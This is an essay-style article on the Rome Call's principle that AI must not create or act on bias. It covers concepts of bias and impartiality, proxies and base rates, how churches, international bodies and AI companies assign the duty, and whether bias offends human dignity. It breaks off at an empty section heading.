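# Bias and impartiality in AI systems: the duty not to create or act on bias, and its link to human dignity

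## The rule against bias and the words it uses

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a short declaration that lists six principles for artificial intelligence: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The fourth, impartiality, reads "do not create or act according to bias, thus safeguarding fairness and human dignity". The Academy, a Vatican body that studies the ethics of medicine and technology, signed the Call in Rome on 28 February 2020 together with Microsoft, IBM, the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) and Italy's Ministry of Innovation. The initiative's web page, Rome Call's *The call*, lists these first signatories and restates the fourth principle more plainly: AI systems "must not follow or create biases".

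The Call takes its moral premises from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. From Article 1 it takes the claim that all human beings "are born free and equal in dignity and rights". Human dignity here means the equal worth that every person has regardless of traits or achievements, though philosophers explain this idea in very different ways. The grounds on which algorithms must not discriminate come from Article 2, including race, sex, religion, language, political opinion, social origin and property. The article does not name age or disability, so the closing words of its list, "other status", have to cover them.

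The Call does not define bias, impartiality or fairness. How much the fourth principle requires, and whether anyone could obey it, depends on how a reader defines those words.

### Creating bias and acting on it

The principle prohibits both creating bias and acting on it. Creating bias is a fault in how people build a system. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) describes a developer who assembles a collection of faces by automatically downloading pictures of celebrities. Because of this shortcut, software that learns to recognise faces from the collection will probably make more mistakes with members of groups that are rare among celebrities.

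To act on bias is to make a decision based on it, even if the bias came from somewhere else. Fazelpour and Danks also describe a university that uses the records of past students to predict who will succeed. If racism within the university has held minority students back, the records will correctly show that they succeeded less often, and the model will predict a lower chance of success for the next minority applicant. Even if the people who built the model copied the records faithfully, an admissions office that rejects the applicant because of this prediction acts on the racism that held back earlier students.

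The same defect can fall under either prohibition, depending on what the makers intended. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) discusses a self-driving car that was trained only on American roads and performs badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. If the makers meant to sell it worldwide, they built it on the wrong data. If they meant it for the United States and a buyer shipped it abroad, the fault lies in how it was used. The Call covers both cases, since it refers to responsibilities "from design through to distribution and use".

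One objection, which Fazelpour and Danks call the neutrality thesis, would leave the first prohibition with nothing to apply to. It holds that an algorithm is just mathematics and is no more biased than a hammer, so only the people who use it can be biased. Fazelpour and Danks reply that developers almost always tune an algorithm to do well on some measure of success, and that somebody has to choose the measure. Suppose the university counts first-year grades as success, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. The model may then rank them lower than a model of second-year grades would, even though both use the same mathematics. Stinson (2022), in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, discusses the same dispute and cites recommender systems, which suggest what to read or watch next, as a case where critics have located the bias in the algorithm itself. The reply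 to the neutrality thesis seems right, because a hammer has no measure of success built into it, but it does not show that any particular measure is wrong.

### Statistical, cognitive and moral bias

Danks and London use "bias" to mean any deviation from a standard, a sense they describe as older and more neutral. Fazelpour and Danks add that the deviation is systematic, meaning that errors lean in one direction rather than scatter. The kind of bias depends on the standard.

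In statistics, the standard is the true value. A method of estimating a quantity $\theta$ is biased if its average result over many uses differs from $\theta$. The bias is $E[\hat\theta]-\theta$, where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate. Statisticians often accept bias on purpose, because a method's expected squared error equals the square of its bias plus its variance, which measures how widely its results scatter from one sample to the next. An unbiased method with a variance of 100 has an expected squared error of 100. A method whose results average 3 units too high but have a variance of only 25 has an expected squared error of 9 + 25 = 34, so it is the better choice. Danks and London mention this trade-off, which helps most with small samples, as a good reason to prefer a biased estimator.

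Psychologists, following Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, use "bias" to mean systematic errors of human judgement. People tend to judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, a site about human reasoning, the heuristic is not itself a bias, since it is useful even though it also produces predictable mistakes. Such mistakes can pass into AI through the people who supply the data. A company that defines a "good employee" by managers' performance reviews passes the managers' leanings on to its software.

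Moral bias is deviation from a norm about how to treat people. Danks and London cite American figures in which women make up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population. Whether either imbalance is a moral bias depends on what caused it and on what a just distribution of jobs would look like, and the percentages don't show either. Danks and London find the engineering figure more suspicious, given the history of workplace discrimination against women.

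Statistical bias and moral bias can each occur without the other. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan illustrate this with two Amazon examples in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning. If Amazon's estimates of delivery times were consistently a few hours too early, they would be statistically biased, but this would be a nuisance at worst. In 2016 journalists found that Amazon's free same-day delivery reached White residents at more than double the rate for Black residents in many US cities. Amazon answered that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost and that race was not an explicit factor. Even if this is true and its cost estimates were exactly right, so that the system had no statistical bias, it still gave Black customers worse service, in a pattern shaped by a history of segregation. Barocas and colleagues remark that a preference for postcodes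 ending in an odd digit would not have caused a similar outcry.

Some philosophers doubt that "bias" has a blameless sense. Thomas Kelly's book on bias, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, separates the biased coin, which nobody blames, from the biased referee, who departs from a norm of impartiality. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the non-pejorative sense. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* raises a more practical worry. In policy debates, calling an algorithm biased means demanding that others repair it, compensate people or restrict its use, and those others may not share the moral view behind the demand. Both are reasons to name the standard whenever one calls something biased.

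They are also reasons not to read the fourth principle literally. Nobody could build a system free of bias by every standard because, as Danks and London explain, some facts about people carry real information about an outcome, yet law or morality forbids their use. A system must therefore depart from either the moral or legal standard by using those facts or the statistical standard by ignoring them. Danks and London also describe hypothetical designers who deliberately train a health-care system on data that differ from present reality, so that it will not perpetuate an existing injustice. These designers create bias and so break the rule if it is read literally, but they comply with it if its purpose is to protect fairness and dignity, as its second half states.

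### Impartial towards whom, and in what

The heading "impartiality" may not supply the missing standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) argues that defining impartiality as freedom from bias already assumes a moral view, because calling a consideration a bias implies that it is right to exclude it.

In *Impartiality*, the moral philosopher Bernard Gert (2005) defines impartiality in terms of an agent, a group and a respect, meaning a kind of action. The agent is impartial towards the group in that respect exactly when it makes no difference to the agent's actions which members of the group they help or harm. Calling somebody impartial has no definite meaning unless one specifies the group and the respect. Gert's example is a teacher who grades her pupils' exams without favour but calls on boys more often than girls. Similarly, a program that screens loan applications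 may be impartial between men and women but partial between young and old.

The definition covers very different kinds of conduct. A judge owes the parties impartiality when she applies the law, and she should give the evidence the weight it deserves. A parent who is impartial among her children cares for and protects them all regardless of merit, and may put all of them ahead of the neighbours' children. The Stanford entry describes a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee and must be impartial in both settings, but should judge only the job candidates on merit. A lottery is impartial in a stricter sense, because nothing about the people involved affects the result. That can be wrong. A parent who has promised an heirloom to one son and then tosses a coin between him and his brother is perfectly impartial but breaks the promise.

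Gert also denied that being impartial means treating like cases alike, which most philosophers take for granted. He imagined a disgruntled baseball umpire who every three innings changes the size of the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count against the batter. The umpire judges identical pitches differently and is bad at his job, but he is impartial between the teams as long as he does not care which one gains. By the same reasoning, an AI system that gives the same applicant different answers on Monday and Tuesday violates the Call's fifth principle, reliability, but does not necessarily violate the fourth, impartiality. Gert observed that the justices of the US Supreme Court can split without any of them being partial, because impartial people may rank harms differently.

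Brad Hooker, another moral philosopher, objects that impartial treatment in Gert's sense is not always a duty and is sometimes forbidden. According to the Stanford entry, he finds it more useful to ask whether people apply a rule impartially. They fail to when they are guided by a partiality that conflicts with the distinctions the rule makes decisive. For example, a court can impartially enforce a rule that parents must look after their own children, even though the rule is itself partial. Hooker's version suits automated systems fairly well because they apply one rule to many cases, but it leaves open whether the rule is a good one.

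Fairness requires more than impartiality. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, starts from fairness as the absence of arbitrariness, which means fixing rules in advance, applying them consistently, and giving reasons for the distinctions drawn. Its example of impartiality without much else is an automated system that fines every speeding driver, including politicians but also someone rushing to a sick relative in hospital. Equality means either that people have the same things, such as income or opportunities, or that they relate to one another without anyone ranking as an inferior. Non-discrimination is narrower and only bans certain distinctions between people. A firm that set salaries by drawing lots would not discriminate against anyone, but its staff would be paid unequally and have good grounds for complaint.

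A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability, that law or ethics forbids using to make certain distinctions. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in US law, is treating someone worse because of such a trait. Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in US law, is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

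### Learning from examples

Most current AI systems learn their decision rules from examples instead of having programmers write them out. Barocas and colleagues divide the process into measurement, learning and action. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan, for example, first puts its records of past customers into a table. Each customer has a row, with columns for details such as income, occupation and postcode, and a last column that records whether the customer repaid. This last column is the target variable, which the system learns to predict.

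A learning program then takes a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how much each column counts. It predicts repayment for the customers in the table, compares the predictions with what happened, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The formula with its final weights is the model. Finally, the bank enters a new applicant's details, receives a probability of repayment and acts on it, perhaps by lending to everyone above 80 per cent. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns in much the same way from large amounts of text, by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers then shape its behaviour with further examples, ratings and rewards, in a stage called post-training.

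The learning program gives weight to whatever correlates with repayment in the table, for good reasons or bad. Barocas and colleagues contrast this with how judges sentence defendants. Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges are reluctant to count that against them because they regard the young as less to blame.

A proxy is a seemingly neutral piece of data that carries information about a protected attribute. Where Black and White families live in different districts, postcode is a proxy for race, so a delivery map can divide customers along racial lines even if nobody used race to draw it. Deleting the column for a protected attribute therefore leaves information about that attribute in the data if proxies remain.

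Proxies also expose an ambiguity in Gert's definition when it is applied to machines. On one reading, partiality requires a motive. A loan model has no motive to favour anyone, so every such model is impartial and the word is useless here. On the other reading, it is enough that the outputs vary with people's group, by whatever route, so a model that was never given anyone's race can still be partial because it uses postcodes. The second reading gives the Call's principle something to forbid, but it is very demanding, since a great many facts about people vary with their group.

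Conversely, a protected attribute can stand in for something harmless. Danks and London imagine a trait that is relevant to job performance and acceptable for an employer to consider, but hard to observe and correlated with gender. They ask whether the employer may then use gender in its place, and offer no definite answer.

A base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted trait. Suppose that 90 of every 100 past borrowers in one group repaid their loans, and 75 of every 100 in another. A model given only an applicant's group would produce scores of 90 and 75 per cent. More data about each applicant would separate good risks from bad within each group, but as long as the predictions are right on average for both groups, the scores will still average 90 and 75. This gap causes much of the conflict between mathematical measures of fairness. The base rate also doesn't show why the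 groups differ. Borrowers in the second group may have had lower incomes, or the bank may for years have charged them more interest, which made their loans harder to repay.

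## Who is said to owe the duty: churches, states and companies

Several people contribute to a biased loan decision, including those who chose the records, those who trained the model and those at the bank who decided to rely on its scores. The Rome Call's fourth principle gives an instruction without specifying who must follow it, and the initiative's web page rewords it as something that AI systems themselves "must not" do. Since 2019, churches, international organisations and AI companies have published other statements of the duty, which differ over who owes it, how much it requires and what happens if they fail to meet it.

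### Catholic teaching

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from the Church's offices for doctrine and for culture, holds that only human beings are moral agents, because only they act freely and accept the consequences. On this view, an AI system cannot owe the duty itself. People design the systems and decide what they are for, so people must answer for them. Responsibility starts with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and users share that responsibility. Anyone who delegates a task to an AI system and follows its results remains ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. The note also calls for regulation that keeps all legal entities accountable, which includes companies as well as individuals.

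The note's most demanding passage on bias is about social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour, characteristics or history. The Vatican warns that the data may contain society's prejudices and that a person's past should not deny them the chance to change. The second warning applies even to unbiased data. A bank's record of a customer's missed payments may be accurate, but a lender who refused her for life because of it would leave her no chance to change. In health care, the Vatican's concern is that one systematic error can be repeated across many patients and add up to social inequality.

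*Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter that sets out Church teaching) that Pope Leo XIV published in May 2026, treats bias as a question of social justice as well as personal conduct. In paragraph 80, Leo XIV lists new forms of exclusion that justice requires societies to prevent, including "social groups penalized by opaque algorithms that perpetuate prejudice and discrimination". He wants public oversight of the use of data and technology. Opacity makes the injustice worse because, as he adds later, people find it difficult to object to an exclusion that looks neutral and objective.

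In paragraph 102, Leo XIV warns that employers, lenders and public services risk leaving important decisions entirely to automated systems that seem neutral but reflect and reinforce the stereotypes or ideological bias of their designers and developers. This account of where bias comes from is too narrow if it is meant to cover every case. The university's admissions model in the previous section learned its bias from accurate records, whatever its designers believed. Leo XIV himself observes that developers "cultivate" current AI systems more than they build them, and do not directly design every detail. His account in paragraph 104 is more accurate. He writes there that every technical tool embodies priorities through what it measures, ignores and optimises, and that moral scrutiny has to extend to the data and models. A developer who holds no prejudice can still be at fault for choosing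 a bad measure of success.

In paragraph 105, Leo XIV requires responsibility to be clearly defined at every stage, from designing a system to using it for concrete decisions. Somebody must be able to justify a decision, monitor it and remedy any harm. Under paragraph 109, social justice must shape a system's design from the outset, as well as being protected after its release. For the bank, this would mean asking before training whether past repayment is a fair target if the bank used to charge some groups more interest. Checking the finished model might be too late, because by then the bank has paid for it and has a reason to keep it. In paragraph 111, Leo XIV appeals directly to developers, comparing them to artists and writers, who must consider the values their works convey. He asks developers for transparency and responsibility towards the communities they affect.

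Neither document carries a penalty, though in the Church's view a developer who ignores the Pope has failed morally. Leo XIV writes in paragraph 106 that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough, and he asks for robust laws, independent oversight and, at times, slower adoption of AI.

### UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the General Conference adopted in November 2021, assigns the duty more widely. It applies to "AI actors", anyone involved in at least one stage of an AI system's life, from research to dismantling. The definition includes programmers, universities, companies and end-users, so it covers both the engineers who build a chatbot and a student who uses it for homework. They should all promote social justice and safeguard fairness and non-discrimination in compliance with international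 law. They should also "make all reasonable efforts" to avoid reinforcing or perpetuating biased outcomes, and people should have an effective remedy against discrimination and biased decisions.

According to UNESCO, 193 member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation. Agreement was probably easier because the Recommendation is voluntary. States are to put it into effect through their own laws and policies, and a company that disregards it breaks the law only where a state has made the relevant requirement law.

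The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the G20 countries later took them up. These principles too address AI actors, who should respect non-discrimination, equality and fairness throughout a system's life. How far an actor is accountable for a system depends on the actor's role, the context and the state of the art. The OECD principles are not legally binding either.

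The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has drafted a treaty, the Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, that places duties on states. Under Article 10, each state that joins must take measures to ensure that activities involving AI systems respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination, and must aim to overcome inequalities. A separate article protects human dignity. States must have a way of identifying and reducing risks, and must give people access to a remedy when an AI system has violated their human rights. The people affected must get enough information to contest a decision and be able to complain to an authority.

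The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other firms, a state must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles to them or take other appropriate measures. If a city's housing office and a private landlord use the same biased program to choose tenants, the treaty covers the office directly and the landlord only in the way the state has chosen. Equinet (2024), the network of Europe's national equality bodies, regretted that states were given this choice. It had wanted the treaty to ensure that private activities are fully consistent with human rights, because private firms already have binding duties not to discriminate under national and EU law.

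A Dutch government database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, records that Norway has chosen to apply the treaty's principles to private firms, Ukraine to take other appropriate measures, and the EU to apply the principles through its AI Act. It also shows that by late October 2026 the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, had signed the treaty, but only the EU had ratified it. According to an encyclopaedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

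Even once in force, the treaty would put only modest pressure on governments. Each party would report on its measures within two years of joining, set up a domestic oversight body, and meet the other parties to consult and settle disputes amicably. Any fine on a company would have to come from national law.

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) is also non-binding, but much more concrete about what companies should do. It recommends that governments place obligations on providers, who supply AI systems, and on deployers, who use them. Both should keep records, explain to people what part the system played in a decision about them, and make information about the system's criteria and data available to the authorities. Governments should also introduce discrimination risk assessments, which providers and deployers would carry out before a system goes into use and repeat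 afterwards. The Recommendation recognises discrimination by proxy, so a lender that deletes applicants' race from its data but keeps their postcodes may still be discriminating. It recommends only that governments "strongly encourage" continuous testing and audits.

### Rules written for the model

All of these documents address people and institutions, but some AI companies now also write rules for the model itself. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists fairness, justice and equality among the values Claude should weigh when deciding how to respond. Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against the users it is serving, even if the business deploying it tells it to. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, contained a rule headed "Uphold fairness". Under this rule, the model should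 treat similar cases similarly and, in general, should not favour or disfavour people because of protected traits. Both companies have separate rules on political topics.

A company applies such rules mainly in post-training, by rating the model's answers against them. This method suits language models because they can process written rules. The bank's loan model takes in columns of data such as income and postcode and cannot process written rules, so its makers have to address fairness through the data, the target variable and the cut-off for lending.

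A rule written for an AI system can be treated as a specification, like a standard for how quickly a car's brakes must stop it. The standard describes what the manufacturer has a duty to produce. If the specification is published, outsiders can compare the model's answers with it. Treating the rule this way mostly removes its apparent conflict with the Catholic view that machines cannot owe duties. Leo XIV denies that AI systems have a moral conscience or bear responsibility for consequences.

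However, the specification can cover only part of the duty. If a model ranks job applicants unfairly, the company can retrain it, but the model cannot compensate the applicants who lost out. A rule for the model's conduct also doesn't cover what people decide about its use, such as which customers the company sells to or whether an employer should rank applicants by machine at all.

In paragraph 107 Leo XIV raises a different objection, about who writes the rules. Developers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act in accordance with human values. He argues that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. Those who control the systems would impose their own moral vision, which would become an "invisible infrastructure". He therefore insists on open discussion of the ethical frameworks and on shared standards of social justice for judging them. A company that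 publishes its rules makes them more visible and lets people criticise them, though it can still ignore the criticism. It could reply that somebody has to decide how a model behaves before its release, and that published rules are better than unpublished ones. That seems true and justifies publishing the rules, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have the final say on them.

### Result or reasonable care

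The Rome Call's unqualified "do not" sounds like a duty of result, which is broken whenever the forbidden outcome occurs, however hard people tried to avoid it. UNESCO's "all reasonable efforts" is a duty of care, which is broken only when people did not try hard enough. The OECD's reference to the state of the art also suggests a duty of care.

Suppose a bank tests its loan model thoroughly, finds no unjustified difference between ethnic groups and starts using it. A year later, many families from one minority move into a district where the model has always given low scores, and the model begins to reject applicants from that minority who would have repaid. If the bank could not have foreseen the move and was monitoring its decisions properly, it has met a duty of care, but the rejected applicants have still been denied loans they should have had.

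Care is the more reasonable standard for blame. As the previous section explained, no system can be free of bias by every standard, so a duty to achieve that result would put every developer permanently at fault. But care is a poor standard for deciding whether the applicants are owed anything, since their loss is the same whether or not the bank was careful. UNESCO's text is compatible with both points, because its demand for an effective remedy against biased decisions does not depend on anyone having been careless. If the bank was careful, it would not be blamed but would still have to reconsider the applications. The Council of Europe Recommendation also considers results, noting that using a system that complies with every AI-specific law may still result in discrimination.

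One weakness of a duty of care is that people tend to judge reasonable effort by what others in the same business do. If no lender checks its decisions after the first year, failing to check will look reasonable. Requirements to document and repeat assessments help because they set a minimum that does not depend on the industry's habits.

### Developer and deployer

Nearly every text divides the duty by role. In UNESCO's version, responsibility for decisions based on an AI system must always rest with AI actors, according to their role in the system's life cycle. This is sensible but does not settle much, because in the hard cases each party can plausibly say that another is responsible.

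A small firm might buy access to a general language model and use it to rank job applications. The developer has never seen the applications or the job description, and the firm has no access to the training data. If the model ranks women lower, the developer can say that it never designed the model for hiring, and the firm can say that it trusted a reputable supplier. The Vatican note's claim that those who delegate a task are ultimately responsible would make the firm mostly responsible. This seems harsh, given how little the firm can inspect, although it did choose to use the model for hiring and could have kept a person in charge of the ranking.

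A better division makes each party responsible for what it can know and change. The developer can test the model on typical hiring tasks, disclose the results and warn against uses it has not tested. The firm can compare the rankings with its own judgement of the same applications, check for differences between groups and stop using the model if they appear. The Council of Europe Recommendation supports this division in part, because it would require both parties to provide information about how the system works, the criteria it applied and the data behind it. A developer that withheld its test results would then be responsible for mistakes that the firm could not have detected without them.

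The same reasoning limits UNESCO's very broad class of AI actors. The student with the chatbot can hardly affect the chatbot's biases, so the student owes little beyond not spreading or acting on a plainly prejudiced answer.

### Whether an undefined duty can bind

The Rome Call does not define bias, so its signatories may seem to have no duty at all. A bank that signed it can argue that its model is unbiased because the predictions are right on average for each group, even if a critic calls the model biased for approving a smaller share of applicants from one group. If the bank may choose the definition, it will presumably choose the one its model already meets.

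Vague duties often bind people, however. Negligence law in many countries requires drivers and doctors to take reasonable care, and no statute could list everything this involves. Courts work out the meaning case by case, and people can usually predict the outcome in ordinary cases. An undefined duty therefore needs an interpreter who has authority and is not the person bound by it, and the Rome Call has no such interpreter.

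The Council of Europe treaty relies on existing statutes and court decisions to define discrimination. Its article on equality refers to the prohibition of discrimination "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". The duty may therefore differ from one country to another, and a state whose domestic law protects few groups has less to enforce beyond its international obligations.

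Even without an interpreter, the Call's principle clearly rules out some conduct, such as a bank telling its staff to reject Black applicants regardless of their finances. But the principle gives no guidance in disputes like the one between the bank and its critic, where both sides can claim to be following it, and AI systems most often raise disputes of this kind.

### Cheap signatures and the path to law

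In autumn 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) announced that Microsoft, already a signatory of the Rome Call, had signed an agreement to cooperate on promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Sceptics object that such commitments require little of a company. The Call provides for no inspections or penalties, and a signatory can interpret its terms as it likes. By signing, a company gains a reputation for responsibility, which it may use to persuade legislators that they need not act.

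Defenders reply that shared principles prepare the way for law. UNESCO makes this claim for its own Recommendation, whose preamble says that ethical values and principles can help develop legal norms. There is some evidence that campaigners use them in this way. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), praised the text's position on mass surveillance and the rights it gives to people affected by AI, and complained that the European Commission's draft AI Act lacked such language. Because 193 governments accepted the Recommendation, critics can ask any of them why its laws fall short of those principles.

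This is evidence that principles are useful in argument, which is weaker than evidence that they produce laws. The Commission had published its draft before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. The EU ratified the treaty in 2026 and will apply its principles to private firms through an act it had passed in 2024, which is the reverse of the order the defenders describe. The Council of Europe's work fits their account better. In 2024 it opened the treaty, which has a general article on equality, for signature, and in March 2026 it followed with detailed guidance on records, proxies and impact assessments. But the treaty is not in force, and the guidance leaves legislation to governments.

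The sceptics' charge is therefore fair for a signature on its own, but it becomes weaker the more outsiders can check what the signatory does. A company takes a risk when it lets an equality body test its system, because the body may find discrimination and publish the result. In its Recommendation, the Council of Europe asks governments only to "consider" giving equality bodies the right to run such tests.

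## Why bias might offend human dignity

The Rome Call's fourth principle gives two reasons for the duty to avoid bias: fairness and human dignity. On most views, a lender whose model is biased against a group treats its members unfairly. It is less clear why the lender would also offend their dignity. People usually invoke dignity against torture, slavery or the neglect of the sick, and a rejected loan application seems less serious.

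### Three sources of the idea

In the ancient world a person's dignity depended on rank, but in the modern idea everyone has the same dignity. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration by the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, explains the religious basis for this. In Genesis, God creates human beings, male and female, in his own image. The Dicastery takes this to mean that each of them has a sacred worth that differences of sex, class, politics, culture or religion cannot affect. On this view, nobody has to earn this worth because God gives it. It also does not depend on intelligence, so an unconscious person has all of it. The Church adds that people can recognise equal dignity by reason alone.

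The Dicastery admits that the word "dignity" is ambiguous and distinguishes four senses. Ontological dignity is the worth people have simply because they exist, and they cannot lose it. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so a murderer can lose it. Social dignity concerns living conditions, and existential dignity concerns whether people experience their own lives as dignified.

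The distinction matters for the Rome Call because it helps explain why a worth that nobody can lose might still need safeguarding. A lender who rejects a woman because of her ethnicity fails to respect her worth but does not reduce it. If many such refusals leave her without a home, they also damage her social dignity, because she has to live in conditions that contradict her worth.

Immanuel Kant connected dignity with the capacity to reason and to choose one's own ends. He required people to treat others "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" is important because people can use each other without doing anything wrong, as when a bank uses its borrowers to make a profit and they use the bank to buy houses. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, reports two modern readings of the rule. According to Peter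 Schaber, we treat people merely as means when we treat them in ways they could not reasonably consent to. Christine Korsgaard regards coercion and deception as the basic cases, because they give the victim no chance to choose the end.

Kant's rule against treating people merely as means fits some biased systems better than others. Applicants cannot agree to a secret criterion that counts against them, so a lender who uses one may be breaking the rule. But an employer who refuses to consider Black applicants is not using them for anything. If this employer offends their dignity, it must be for another reason.

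The third source is German constitutional law. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. The Federal Constitutional Court has interpreted this through the "object formula", under which the state must not make a person a mere object of its action. In 1969, for example, the court ruled that the state may not treat people like things in an inventory by compulsorily registering and cataloguing their entire personality.

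Taken literally, the formula forbids too much, since every tax office and police force makes people the objects of its work. In a ruling on the bugging of homes, the Federal Constitutional Court (2004) accepted that a criminal investigation does not by itself violate the suspect's dignity. The police do violate it, even when they have a good purpose such as solving the crime, if their methods disregard the suspect's individuality as a person or deny the suspect the consideration that everyone can claim in their own right.

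In the same ruling, the German court refused to weigh dignity against other interests, even the prosecution of extremely serious crimes. This makes dignity a powerful ground for complaint, but risky to use loosely. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, imagines a hospital whose software distinguishes malignant from benign tumours with 99 per cent accuracy for the majority and 95 per cent for a minority. If every such gap offended dignity, and nothing could outweigh dignity, the hospital would have to stop using the software even if every alternative were worse for both groups. Anyone who accepts the court's absolute protection of dignity therefore has reason to define offences against it narrowly.

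### The argument from equal worth

The case for linking bias to dignity can be set out in four steps:

1. All persons have equal worth.
2. To treat someone worse because of group membership denies that worth.
3. A biased AI system treats people in this way.
4. So a biased AI system offends human dignity.

All three traditions accept that persons have equal worth. If dignity is that worth, then denying a person's equal worth offends their dignity. The doubtful steps in the argument are the claims about group membership and about AI systems.

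German case law supports the claim about group membership for the worst cases. In proceedings to ban the NPD, a far-right party, the Federal Constitutional Court (2017) held that the guarantee of dignity covers "elementary equality before the law". It also found political ideas aimed at racist discrimination incompatible with that guarantee.

As a general rule, though, the claim is false. Reinhardt gives counterexamples in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*. Nobody under 40 can become president of Germany. An adult with a headache may have an aspirin, but a one-year-old must not, because the drug can trigger Reye's syndrome, which can be fatal. Both rules treat people differently because of their age. A 35-year-old politician may resent being excluded, but it is hard to see how the age limit denies that the politician's worth equals anyone else's. The argument needs an account of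 which distinctions do deny equal worth.

### Demeaning, disrespecting and harming

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether a practice demeans depends on the society and its history. Her best-known example, from Nelson Mandela's autobiography, is that South African prisons under apartheid made Black prisoners wear shorts while White and Asian prisoners wore long trousers. Shorts were arguably more comfortable in that climate, but in the British tradition South Africa inherited, small boys wore shorts and men did not, so the rule marked Black men as children. On Hellman's account, the rule was wrong whether or not it left anyone worse off, whatever the authorities intended, and even if some prisoners did not mind.

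Reinhardt accepts most of this but disagrees with Hellman on two points. Reinhardt thinks anyone can demean another person, not only someone with power over them, as Hellman holds. Hellman also treats demeaning as comparative, because it violates people's equality. Reinhardt replies that the shorts would have demeaned Black prisoners even if White prisoners had worn them too. If that is right, comparing how groups are treated often helps us notice an insult, but the difference in treatment is not what makes it insulting. An organisation could then stop treating one group worse than another and still demean both.

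Another legal philosopher, Benjamin Eidelson, argues that the wrong lies in disrespect, particularly in failing to treat someone as an individual. As Orwat summarises it, treating people as individuals has two conditions. The first is to give proper weight to evidence of how they have used their freedom to shape their lives, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. A bank would break this condition if it rejected a woman who had repaid every debt for ten years because people from her ethnic group default more often, when it could easily have looked at her record. The second is not to judge people's choices in a way that disparages their ability to make them. A bank would break this condition if it turned down a young man because it believed young men cannot help wasting money.

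Eidelson's theory allows for other wrongs. Sahlgren's (2020) master's thesis, *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applies the theory to algorithms and traces the wrong of algorithmic discrimination to the harm it does, its demeaning social meaning and the stigma it reinforces. This explains why it matters which group is disadvantaged. A program that marked down everyone who applied on a Tuesday because of a quirk in its data would be unfair to them and might harm them a good deal, but it would not reinforce a stigma, because there is no history of contempt for Tuesday applicants.

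Harm-based views do not appeal to dignity. Thomsen draws on the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and argues that indirect discrimination by algorithms is morally bad when and because it causes harm. The claim that causing harm is bad is perhaps the least controversial in ethics, so this view starts from a more secure premise than any theory of human worth. It also explains what is bad about ordinary cases, since a patient whose tumour the software misses may die, and an applicant wrongly refused a loan may lose a house.

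The harm done by bias is harder to identify when somebody has to lose whatever the system does. A university with 100 places and several hundred applicants will reject the same number of people however it trains its ranking software. Retraining only changes who is rejected, so it is not obvious that software that mostly rejects minority applicants causes more harm than software that mostly rejects others. Thomsen answers that rejection often harms minority applicants more, because they tend to have less to fall back on. Differential treatment can also harm a whole group. If a hospital used good software to diagnose majority patients and tossed a coin for the rest, many minority patients would be misdiagnosed. Once the practice became known, members of the minority would also "reasonably feel neglected and humiliated", even if they had never been patients, and other people might take the practice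 as evidence that the groups differed in worth.

This answer covers a great deal, but harm alone cannot explain the word "reasonably", since people can feel humiliated for bad reasons. The minority's feeling is reasonable because the hospital acted as if their lives mattered less, which is close to what Hellman means by demeaning. Thomsen does not claim that only harm can make discrimination bad, and the two views seem compatible. Harm is usually enough to explain what is wrong with a wrongly refused loan or a missed tumour, but dignity is needed to explain cases like the prison shorts, where people are insulted but lose little or nothing material.

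### Whether software can disrespect anyone

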